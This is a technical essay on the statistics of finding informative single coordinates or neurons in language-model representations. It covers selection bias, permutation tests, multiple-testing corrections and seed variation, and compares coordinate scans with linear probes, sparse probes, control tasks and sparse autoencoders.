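The best accuracy expected by chance depends much more on the number of sentences than on the number of coordinates. Scanning all 12 layers of BERT-base (9,216 coordinates) instead of one (768) raises it only from 59.5% to 61.5% on RTE. Using four times as many sentences would halve its excess over 50%. Lowering it to 51% for 768 coordinates takes about 25,000 sentences.

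Real coordinates are not independent, which lowers these figures. If two rules give the same answer for most sentences, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, so scoring the second rule adds little to the chance of finding a high score. If every pair of rules agrees on 75% of the sentences, their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the expected best score on RTE falls to 56.7%.

Averaging over seeds can also lower the figure, depending on the order of the steps. A researcher might fine-tune the model four times, average each coordinate's score over the runs and then take the highest average. If the chance errors were independent across runs, they would partly cancel and the expected best would be 54.8%. In practice they would cancel less, because all four runs are tested on the same 277 pairs. If the researcher instead takes the best score from each run and averages the four,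 the expected value stays at 59.5%.

### Another look at the best-coordinate results

Rudman and colleagues fitted each cut-off on training sentences, so the validation score of any one coordinate is unbiased. But their results for the best coordinate are the highest of these scores, which biases them upward, and they don't state whether they took the maximum before or after averaging over their four seeds. Their experiment on the highest-variance coordinate avoids this bias because choosing by variance doesn't involve the labels, so GPT-2's 91.69% on SST-2 needs no correction for it.

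The estimates here are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper. Its main findings on the larger tasks still hold. BERT's best coordinate was 89.66% accurate on QNLI, where chance would produce about 52%. Picking the best of several informative coordinates still overstates its accuracy somewhat. If 20 coordinates each had a true accuracy of 89% and made independent errors, luck would raise the best measured accuracy by 0.8 points on QNLI and 2.0 points on SST-2. The true loss from using one coordinate may therefore be slightly larger than reported, particularly where the reported loss is under a point.

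On RTE, the best coordinates in DistilBERT, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M scored 55.69%, 55.59% and 55.32%. These scores are all below the 59.5% we would expect from the best of 768 independent useless coordinates (59.1% for Pythia-70M, which has only 512), so they are no evidence that any coordinate carried information about the task. Chance is also a simpler explanation for the unremarkable variances of these coordinates, at the 31st, 38th and 19th percentiles, because a coordinate that scores best by luck can have any variance.

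Five of the seven cases in which one coordinate beat the full model are on RTE. For BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M, the accuracies are consistent with averages over four runs on all 277 pairs, or 1,108 predictions in total. If so, the coordinate leads by 5 to 11 correct answers, or about one to three per run. Choosing the best of hundreds of coordinates could easily produce a lead of that size.

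The three largest gains come from even fewer examples. RoBERTa's accuracies on RTE, like all of Pythia-410M's, are multiples of 1/128. Averages over four runs of 128 examples each would come in steps of 1/512, and only about a quarter of them would be multiples of 1/128. The paper does not give the number of examples, but each of these accuracies was most likely computed from about 128 predictions in total.

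| Case | Full model | Best coordinate | Lead, if out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M on QQP | 85.94% | 89.84% | 5 examples |
| RoBERTa on RTE | 76.56% | 79.69% | 4 examples |
| Pythia-410M on QNLI | 91.41% | 93.75% | 3 examples |

A sign test shows how weak this evidence is. It uses only the examples on which the two classifiers disagree, and gives the probability that a fair coin would favour one side at least as strongly. Even if the coordinate was right in every disagreement, which is the most favourable case for it, the two-sided p-values are 0.06, 0.13 and 0.25, without correcting for having picked the best coordinate. None of the seven cases is good evidence that a single coordinate can outperform the whole representation.

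With 128 predictions, the chance level for the best coordinate rises to about 64%. Pythia-410M's best coordinate on RTE scored 60.94%, so that result is compatible with chance too.

### The same mistake in brain scans and gene studies

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because a brain scan measures activity at around 100,000 small volumes, called voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the type of judgement with more than 90% accuracy.

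They got equivalent results when they replaced the recordings with random numbers, because they had used the test half of the data to help choose the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the type of judgement also dropped to chance, while accuracy for the type of object dropped to about 75% and remained significant. The faulty analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect for the type of object and produced a false one for the type of judgement.

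Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the biased figure may not have mattered to the main claim and the bias may often have been small.

Selection can also distort comparisons between conditions. Researchers simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B on the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although there was no true difference. A researcher scanning coordinates would make the same error by picking the coordinate that best predicts sentiment, then using the same sentences to argue that it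 predicts sentiment better than topic.

Chance can also distort comparisons before and after fine-tuning. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of these neurons were probably just less active than usual when first measured, so their activity would have risen without the treatment. Similarly, coordinates that score unusually badly in a pretrained model will tend to score better in a second scan on fresh sentences, even without fine-tuning.

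In genetics, the candidates are genes and there are often very few samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, took 62 samples of colon tissue, each with measurements of 2,000 genes, and shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" so that any gene could be informative only by chance. They then used a standard method to choose 128 genes and estimated the resulting classifier's error by leaving out one sample at a time, training on the rest and testing on the omitted sample. The estimated error was close to zero because they had used the omitted sample to choose the genes, even though the classifier had not trained on it. When they repeated the choice of genes within each round of testing, the error was 40–45%, about what one would expect with meaningless labels.

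### Splitting the data three ways

The simplest remedy is to use separate sentences for each of three steps:

1. Fit the cut-off and direction for every coordinate on the first set.
2. Score every coordinate on the second set and choose the best.
3. Score the chosen coordinate on the third set, and report that score.

The third score is unbiased however many coordinates the researcher tried, provided the researcher does not choose again after seeing it. For a fine-tuned model, the second and third sets should also contain only sentences not used in fine-tuning. SST-2 has so many training sentences that setting aside 5,000 before fine-tuning does little harm.

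RTE is harder, with 2,490 training pairs. If the researcher splits its 277 validation pairs in half, the final score is unbiased, but it comes from only about 139 pairs and has a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

Cross-validation uses small datasets more efficiently. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, uses nine to fit and to choose the best coordinate, scores that coordinate on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. As Ambroise and McLachlan stress, the researcher must choose again in every round, so different rounds may produce different coordinates. The average score therefore measures how well the procedure of scanning and taking the best coordinate works, and is little evidence about any particular coordinate. If the same coordinate wins in all ten rounds, it is reasonable to treat the score as that coordinate's.

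### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test answers a slightly different question, which is whether the highest score in the scan is higher than luck would produce. It needs no third set and no assumption about how the coordinates are correlated. The researcher first computes each rule's predictions on the held-out sentences, then shuffles the held-out labels many times:

```
P = held-out predictions, one row per sentence, one column per coordinate
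y = held-out labels
M = highest accuracy of any column of P, compared with y
count = 0
repeat B times:
    y_shuffled = y in random order
    M_shuffled = highest accuracy of any column of P, compared with y_shuffled
    if M_shuffled >= M: count = count + 1
p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)
```

Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the representations but leaves the representations unchanged. If hundreds of coordinates give nearly the same predictions, they still do after the shuffle, so the shuffled maxima are lower than they would be if the coordinates were independent. Unlike the 59.5% figure, the test therefore accounts for correlations between coordinates. For RTE, each shuffle requires comparing 277 × 768 = 212,736 predictions with labels, so a thousand shuffles take seconds on a laptop.

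The test must compare the highest true score with the highest score from each shuffle of the labels, whichever coordinate produces it. A common mistake is to compare the best-scoring coordinate only with its own shuffled scores. It would usually beat nearly all of them even if it were useless, because it was selected for having the highest true score. The shuffled maxima also give a threshold for the rest of the scan. Any coordinate whose true score exceeds 95% of them is significant, with at most a 5% chance of even one false positive if all the coordinates are useless.

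If the sentences come in pairs, such as an ambiguous question and its clearer rewrite, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. Otherwise the shuffled labels would lose the paired structure of the real data. When the classes are very unequal in size, balanced accuracy is a better score for the test, for the same reasons as in an ordinary scan.

A low p-value rules out only luck in the choice of coordinate. A coordinate that tracks question length would also get a low p-value if length differs between the classes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point about networks that have learned nothing. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested, it found voxels that seemed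 to predict the emotions in the pictures.

The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are random. It averages the token vectors of 300 film-review sentences and tests whether each principal component (one of the directions along which the vectors vary most) correlates with sentiment. Several components in several layers appear significant without a correction for the number of tests, but according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive such a correction. An ordinary probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment to some extent, and the correction might not remove that result. One likely reason is that different words still produce different vectors when the weights are random, so a probe can learn that some words are more common in positive reviews.

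To test whether *training* made a coordinate informative, the researcher should also scan a copy of the model with random weights, because shuffling the labels doesn't test this. The best coordinate in the trained model should score clearly higher than the best one in the random model.

### Counting the informative coordinates

Researchers often want to know how many coordinates are informative, not just whether the best one is. Testing each of 768 uninformative coordinates at the 5% level would give about 38 false positives.

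The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each coordinate needs a p-value below 0.05/768 = 0.000065. This requires an accuracy of about 61.5% on RTE, 56.5% on SST-2 and 52.6% on QNLI. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many weakly informative coordinates when the test set is small. It is also stricter than necessary when the coordinates are correlated, whereas the permutation test accounts for the correlation.

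The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the coordinates that the researcher reports. The researcher sorts the d p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/d,

then reports the first k coordinates. The smallest p-value faces the same limit as under Bonferroni, but the 50th only needs to be below 0.0033. On average, at most 5% of the reported coordinates are then false positives, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain sense. If 100 coordinates pass, about five may be useless, and the procedure cannot identify which.

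The p-values can come from a binomial test of each coordinate's held-out accuracy. Permutation p-values are less convenient. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough for a single test at the 5% level, such as the test on the maximum. But for only one of 768 coordinates to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at that level, at least 15,359 shuffles are needed.

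### Three kinds of seed

Chance also affects the steps before the scan. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A paper that reports "results over four seeds" may have varied any of three things.

A *data seed* determines which sentences are sampled and how they are split. The model stays the same, so coordinate 217 is the same quantity each time. Variation across data seeds shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of sentences. Repeating the scan with a new data seed takes less compute than with any other kind of seed, because the vectors are already stored.

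A *fine-tuning seed* usually determines the starting weights of the classification head, the order of the training sentences and which units dropout switches off at each step. Because all runs start from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning is short, it makes sense to compare the same coordinate, say 217, across runs. Rudman and colleagues used four seeds of this kind.

A *pretraining seed* determines the whole model's starting weights, so a coordinate's index has no shared meaning across runs with different seeds. If we swap coordinates 217 and 500 of a transformer's residual stream in every matrix and normalisation weight that touches them, the model still computes the same function. Random initialisation makes both versions equally likely, and the Adam optimiser treats every coordinate by the same rule. Adam can therefore cause a feature to line up with an axis, but nothing in the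 training determines which one.

Averages over fine-tuning seeds can hide very different runs. DistilBERT's full accuracy on RTE averaged 55.14%, while always giving the more common answer would score 52.7%. Four runs of about 55% would produce that average, but so would three runs that learned nothing and a fourth that reached 62.5%. Scanning the three failed runs could find only noise, and averaging the scans from all four would obscure whatever the fourth had learned. Failed runs are most likely on small tasks such as RTE, so it makes sense to report each run separately and scan only those that learned the task, using an exclusion rule fixed in advance.

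Rudman and colleagues may have averaged each coordinate over the seeds before taking the maximum. In that case, BERT's best-coordinate result of 89.66% on QNLI describes a single coordinate that did well in all four runs. If they instead took the maximum in each run, the figure could describe four different coordinates and would not show that any one of them is stable across seeds.

### Neurons that recur across pretraining runs

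Researchers have to match neurons across pretraining seeds by what the neurons respond to. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. It correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

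Searching tens of thousands of neurons for the best match can turn up a spurious one by chance, just as searching for the best coordinate can, but a very large sample makes this risk very small. With 100 million independent tokens, the correlation between two unrelated neurons would have a standard deviation of 0.0001, so even the best of 40,000 unrelated matches would reach only about 0.0004. Tokens in running text are not independent, which can make chance correlations larger, but they could be many times larger and still be small.

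Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation, so they are probably the more promising ones to study. Because the percentage of universal neurons is low, a neuron that predicts the label in one pretrained model probably has no similar neuron in a second model trained the same way from a different seed. The second model may still represent the same information along a direction that is not an axis, or across several neurons.

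*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and disabling them significantly increased the models' loss. Both studies looked at feed-forward neurons, so the percentages may not apply to residual-stream coordinates.

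Few researchers can afford to pretrain several models, but some developers publish models pretrained from different seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to resolve ambiguous words, used nine published seeds of the very small Pythia-14M to check whether the heads it had found emerge at similar times and places in each model. Researchers could use the same models to test, with little compute, whether a scan finds a similar peak in each.

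### When a peak recurs for the wrong reason

A peak that appears in every fine-tuning run is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, but it may still have little to do with the task, for two common reasons.

The first is that all four runs use the same test set, so a chance pattern in it can recur in every run. Suppose a useless coordinate happens to be a little higher for the positive sentences in that set. If fine-tuning barely changes the coordinate, it will look informative in all four runs, and the recurrence will add almost nothing to the evidence from one run. Scoring each run on different held-out sentences solves this.

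The second reason is that some coordinates stand out whatever the task, such as the outlier dimensions that GPT-2 keeps from pretraining. If a scan tends to rank large coordinates highly, these outliers will come near the top for every task and every seed, so they will be stable across seeds without being specific to any task.

Antverg and Belinkov applied Probeless, their ranking by raw mean difference, to the 768 coordinates in layer 7 of multilingual BERT. The top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 for number in French shared 70, whereas two random selections of 100 would share about 13. The model may use the same coordinates for number in both languages. Alternatively, coordinates with large values may make both lists regardless of the attribute, because the lists come from the same model and the ranking depends on scale. Comparing the list for Spanish number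 with one for an unrelated attribute, such as tense, would separate the two explanations.

If fine-tuning separates the classes along the same large coordinate for every task, that coordinate can be informative for all of the tasks without being specific to any of them. Calling it a sentiment coordinate would then be misleading.

### Reporting how stable a peak is

A useful report gives the chosen coordinate's score and rank in each run, with the score measured on sentences that were not used to choose it. The ranks matter because two coordinates could have the same average accuracy even if one ranks first in all four runs and the other ranks 1st, 3rd, 40th and 300th.

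For a longer list of coordinates, the natural measure is the overlap between the top k of two runs. If the two lists were random selections from d coordinates, each member of the first list would have a k/d chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

k × k/d = k²/d.

Two lists of 100 coordinates drawn independently at random from 768 would share 13 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so an overlap of 20 or more would be unusual. Two random lists of 10 would share 0.13 on average, so even two shared coordinates would be surprising. Three random lists of 100 would have 1.7 coordinates in common on average.

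These values are too low when the runs share a test set. If the scores of useless coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 between two runs, the expected overlap of the top 100 is about 36 instead of 13. A permutation test can find the right baseline here too. The researcher shuffles the held-out labels, rescores both runs with the same shuffled labels, and counts the overlap between the two resulting top-100 lists. Repeating this many times shows how much overlap chance alone would produce with a shared test set.

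The last comparison is with runs on other tasks. Suppose that two runs fine-tuned on SST-2 share 8 of their top 10 coordinates, while a run on SST-2 and a run on QNLI share 7. Nearly all of the stability would come from coordinates that stand out for both tasks. If the SST-2 and QNLI runs shared only 1, the stable coordinates would be largely specific to sentiment, or at least to something that distinguishes the classes in SST-2 but not in QNLI.

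## Comparing the scan with linear probes

A scan sometimes finds no notable peak even though a linear probe on the same representations predicts the label almost perfectly. This happens when each coordinate carries a little of the information, because the probe uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates while a threshold rule uses only one at a time.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose that a representation has d coordinates, each with the same separation δ between two equally common classes, and that the noise within each class follows independent bell curves. Scale every coordinate to a within-class standard deviation of 1, flip signs so that class 1 is always the higher class, and add the coordinates together. The class means of the sum then lie d·δ apart. The variances add up to d, so the standard deviation of the sum is √d, and its separation is d·δ/√d = √d·δ. The best accuracies are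 therefore

one coordinate: Φ(δ/2)  all d coordinates: Φ(√d·δ/2).

With d = 768 and δ = 0.2, a classifier using one coordinate is 54.0% accurate. Accuracy rises to 62.4% with ten coordinates, 84.1% with a hundred, and 99.7% with all 768.

A scan on a small test set could badly misrepresent this case. Among 768 such coordinates, each with a true accuracy of 54.0%, the highest-scoring one would reach about 63.5% by chance on the 277 validation pairs of RTE and would look like a peak.

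The gain from adding coordinates depends heavily on their noise being independent. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the accuracy of the sum drops from 99.7% to 62.3%, because the shared noise does not average out. Real coordinates are correlated in complicated ways, so the only way to measure how much task information they carry together is to train a probe on them.

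### The same information on different axes

Whether information looks concentrated or spread out also depends on the axes. For example, suppose two coordinates have independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the class means differ by 2 on the first and by 0 on the second. A scan gives accuracies of 84.1% and 50%, so the information looks fully concentrated in the first coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a gap of 2/√2 = 1.41 on each new axis and leaves the noise unchanged. Both coordinates now score 76.0%, so the information looks evenly spread, although the points have not moved relative to each other.

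In 768 dimensions, a rotation could spread the same gap evenly across all coordinates, so that each scored 51.4%. A linear probe would be 84.1% accurate in all these cases, because its weights can be rotated with the axes. An L2 penalty does not change this, since rotation preserves the length of the weight vector.

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained small neural networks to predict grammatical properties of words from projections of their pretrained BERT vectors. They looked for the fewest dimensions that kept accuracy within five points of the best. In layer 4, six dimensions were enough to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags with 88% accuracy. They then tried to find a small subset of the original coordinates that would also suffice, starting from a trained probe and repeatedly zeroing the coordinate whose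 removal reduced accuracy least. They had to keep more than half of the 768 coordinates.

That number is an upper bound, as they point out, because removing coordinates one at a time can miss a smaller set that works. They also didn't retrain the probe during the removals, which probably raised the number further. Even so, six directions is far fewer than several hundred coordinates. By contrast, Fukuhata and Kano found that two coordinates were nearly enough after fine-tuning BERT on tasks with two classes.

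### A useless coordinate that helps

A coordinate that scores at chance in a scan can still improve a linear probe. Suppose coordinate 1 is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, plus an amount n that depends on the review's length, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If n has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to sentiment, a threshold on coordinate 1 is 68.6% accurate. Coordinate 2 equals n, so a threshold on it is 50% accurate. A linear probe can subtract coordinate 2 from coordinate 1, which removes the effect of length and raises accuracy to 97.7%.

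A scan would rank coordinate 2 last, while a fully trained probe would give it a weight equal in size to coordinate 1's but opposite in sign. So a coordinate can have a large weight in a linear probe without carrying any information about the label on its own.

Linear probes can also miss information that a representation contains. If the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common, each coordinate alone gives 50% accuracy. No weighted sum of the two can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, although the two values together determine the label.

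### From one coordinate to all of them

Two methods are useful compromises between the threshold rule and the full probe. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k coordinates. A difference-in-means classifier takes the direction from the average vector of one class to that of the other and applies a threshold to each vector's projection onto it.

| Method | What it fits | Data it needs | What a high held-out score shows |
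|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | A cut-off and the order of the classes | Dozens of examples to fit, often thousands to pick the best coordinate reliably | This number alone predicts the label |
| k-sparse probe | k weights and a cut-off, after choosing the k coordinates | More as k grows, mainly for the choice | These k numbers together predict it |
| Difference in means | Two average vectors and a cut-off | Often a hundred or so, if the noise is similar in all directions | The classes differ along the line between their means |
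| Full linear probe | d weights and a cut-off | Several times d, or fewer with a penalty | Some weighted sum of the coordinates predicts it |

The amounts of data are rough, but the difference-in-means figure follows from the earlier example. With 768 coordinates of separation 0.2 and only 100 training sentences, each estimated gap is very noisy. But the errors are unrelated to the true gaps, so the resulting direction still classifies about 97% of new sentences correctly. A scan of the same 100 sentences would have almost no chance of telling one of these coordinates from a useless one.

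The difference-in-means method ignores correlations between coordinates. In the length example, the class means differ only on coordinate 1, so the difference-in-means direction is coordinate 1, with its 68.6% accuracy. The full probe can learn to subtract coordinate 2. However, this flexibility also lets a linear probe on 768 coordinates fit practically any labelling of up to 769 sentences perfectly, so its training accuracy on a small dataset is uninformative.

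A high score from a full probe is also the weakest evidence of what the model itself represents. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" along separate directions. A linear probe can add the two and detect red triangles, even if the model never computes that combination.

### What sparse probes found

Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people. For each feature and layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference between class means, then compared several ways of choosing k of them. One method took the neurons with the largest differences. Another trained a probe on all 1,024 and kept those with the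 largest weights. The slowest searched for the provably best subset, but only among the top 50 neurons and for at most one minute.

These are the F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer in each case:

| Choice of neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
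| Largest weights in a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

Most of the performance comes from a single well-chosen neuron, and adding seven more raises the score by only six to nine points. This supports scanning feed-forward neurons individually. Ranking neurons one by one also does nearly as well as searching for the best set, which is reassuring because the top eight could all have carried the same information. The random neurons do surprisingly well, perhaps partly because they too came from the 1,024 that had passed the first filter.

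The averages hide features that no small set of neurons could predict. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that tell true factual statements from false ones, sparse probes did badly. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. A scan of single neurons would have found very little of this information.

Their main explanation for features that need several neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has coordinates, so features have to share them. To look for superposition, they took 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other contexts. Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. In Pythia-1B, summing the activations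 of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text, presumably because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

Features could also share neurons simply because they lie at arbitrary angles to the axes. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues trained one-input probes on single neurons and on random mixtures of neurons. The 50 best neurons predicted the phrases better than the 50 best mixtures, so the axes do matter. The claim that there are more features than neurons rests mostly on the fact that a large model can respond appropriately to more names and phrases than it has neurons.

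A low score with one neuron (k = 1) and a high score with three (k = 3) are not enough to show superposition. A model might have one neuron for "alive", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". A probe for living female soccer players would then need all three, although none of them is shared between unrelated features. The single-neuron score can also fall in larger models because their neurons are more specialised. A small model may have one neuron that responds to all capitalised text, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting.

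A high score at k = 1 can be misleading. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen negative examples that they hardly affected the score.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often rank coordinates, give a probe the top k, and treat its accuracy as a measure of the ranking's quality. Antverg and Belinkov call this a pitfall because the accuracy also depends on the probe, which may be good enough to do well with badly chosen coordinates or too poor to make use of well-chosen ones.

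Besides Linear, which ranks coordinates by probe weights, and Probeless, which ranks them by gaps between class means, the comparison included a third ranking, Gaussian, from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. This method fits a d-dimensional Gaussian to each class, which also gives the class's distribution over any subset of coordinates. It can therefore add coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the classifier, without retraining.

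Antverg and Belinkov tested the three rankings, their reverses and a random ranking with both the Linear and the Gaussian classifier. They did this for 156 combinations of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat random and random beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. The rest fell into two odd patterns. In one, the Gaussian classifier with random coordinates, or even with a reversed ranking, beat the Linear classifier with its own best coordinates. In the other, the Gaussian classifier performed poorly and the Linear one beat it with random or reversed rankings. This happened where few informative coordinates followed a bell curve, and adding more coordinates sometimes made the Gaussian classifier worse than always guessing the most common class.

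Under the usual method, these wins would have been attributed to the rankings. But with the Linear classifier held fixed, Gaussian's coordinates gave better results than Linear's own for small sets and worse results for large ones. Gaussian seems good at finding a few informative coordinates and worse at ordering the rest.

A coordinate scan mostly avoids the problem, since the same kind of classifier scores every coordinate. The problem returns when a researcher feeds the winners of a scan to a stronger classifier and credits the scan with the result. Giving that classifier k random coordinates, and the k lowest-ranked ones, shows how much of the accuracy the ranking deserves. (Whether the model itself uses the top coordinates is a separate question, and the subject of the paper's second pitfall.)

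### Control tasks and selectivity

One way for a classifier to do well with bad coordinates is to memorise. "Walk" is usually a verb, so a probe that has learned to recognise the word can get the right tag without any information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe in two steps: give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabel the whole dataset so that each word always has its random tag. A probe can only do well on this control task by memorising words. Its selectivity is

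accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the representation encodes grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on this task, but probes on its second layer were much more selective.

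Hernandez and Andreas included the same control in their search for small subspaces. In layer 4 of BERT, the real tags needed six dimensions and the random tags needed 128. This suggests that six dimensions were enough because of how BERT represents grammar, not because the probes could fit any labels in so few. Antverg and Belinkov also measured selectivity, and found that the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the Linear one once it had enough coordinates. Memorising probably explains some of the Gaussian classifier's wins with bad rankings.

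*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because random tags make the task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to selectivity that measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate. The paper reports that description length, unlike selectivity, does not depend on choosing the probe's settings carefully.

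Memorising is hardly a concern for a single cut-off. Properties such as length are a bigger problem for a scan, and researchers can adapt the control to those. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves everything that position alone can predict. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

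Researchers could run the same control on the ambiguity neurons by shuffling the labels among questions with the same number of tokens.

High selectivity on the standard control is not enough to show that a representation encodes the property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets it that way. The control's random labels rule out memorisation, but a probe that relies on length or vocabulary can still be highly selective, because those properties predict the real labels and not the random ones.

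### One direction against the full probe

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether one direction in Qwen3-0.6B can separate problems that require reasoning from questions that require recalling a fact. The dataset had 200 examples of each kind, and the representations had 1,024 coordinates. In the best of 28 layers, a difference-in-means direction was 99.75% accurate with an AUC of 1.000. The full linear probe had the same scores in its own best layer.

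Nabi also extracted the probe's weight vector as a second direction, and it too matched the full probe. It had to, because a linear probe with two classes is a cut-off along the direction of its weights, so this compares the probe with itself. Only the difference-in-means result is informative, because that direction could have done worse.

Nabi argues that the full probe would have outperformed the difference-in-means direction if the distinction had been spread over several weak signals, such as length, vocabulary and format. But a difference-in-means direction also adds up weak signals, as in the example with 768 coordinates. The tie suggests that correlated noise was not much of an obstacle in this dataset, though it does not show how many separate properties contribute to the direction.

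The scores are also too high for a close comparison. An accuracy of 99.75% on 400 examples means one mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, so the test could not detect a half-point difference between the two methods. Picking the best of 28 layers slightly inflates both scores.

The most serious problem is that the direction may simply distinguish maths problems from trivia, because the reasoning problems came from two mathematics datasets and the factual questions from two trivia datasets. A classifier that used only word frequencies was 96.0% accurate, which Nabi treats as a central limitation. Nabi roughly matched the two groups for length, which reduced the accuracy of a length-only classifier to 64.75%. A probe trained on random labels scored 48.75%, but this control, like selectivity, does not separate reasoning from mathematical vocabulary.

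In the second half of the study, Nabi compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on maths problems. Both versions separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between their difference-in-means directions averaged only 0.45 across layers, where 1 would mean no change. A direction found before further training may therefore need refitting afterwards, even if the information is still there. The same caution seems sensible for a single coordinate and its cut-off, although Nabi did not test single coordinates.

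New kinds of input can be as disruptive as new training. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, the single-coordinate classifiers failed on such inputs, while those on whole attention heads continued to work. But using more coordinates does not guarantee that a probe will generalise. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones.

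Whether a single coordinate or a probe loses more accuracy on new inputs depends on how the coordinates shift. A single coordinate with a separation of 5.54 and a probe that adds up 768 coordinates with a separation of 0.2 each both start at 99.7% accuracy. If new inputs shift the single coordinate by five standard deviations, its accuracy falls to about 51%, while the same shift in one of the probe's 768 coordinates makes almost no difference. If new inputs instead shift every coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations towards the same class, the single coordinate is hardly affected, but the shifts add up in the probe and reduce its accuracy to 50%.

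## Comparing the scan with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can add up the signals from many coordinates, but it needs labels and finds only one direction per task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions without labels, by rewriting each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A researcher can then scan the SAE's latents, one per direction, just like coordinates. Researchers hope that a concept spread over hundreds of coordinates will have a single latent.

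### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a representation x with d coordinates into a longer list z of n numbers, called latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard version, which Gao and colleagues use as a baseline, the equations are

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

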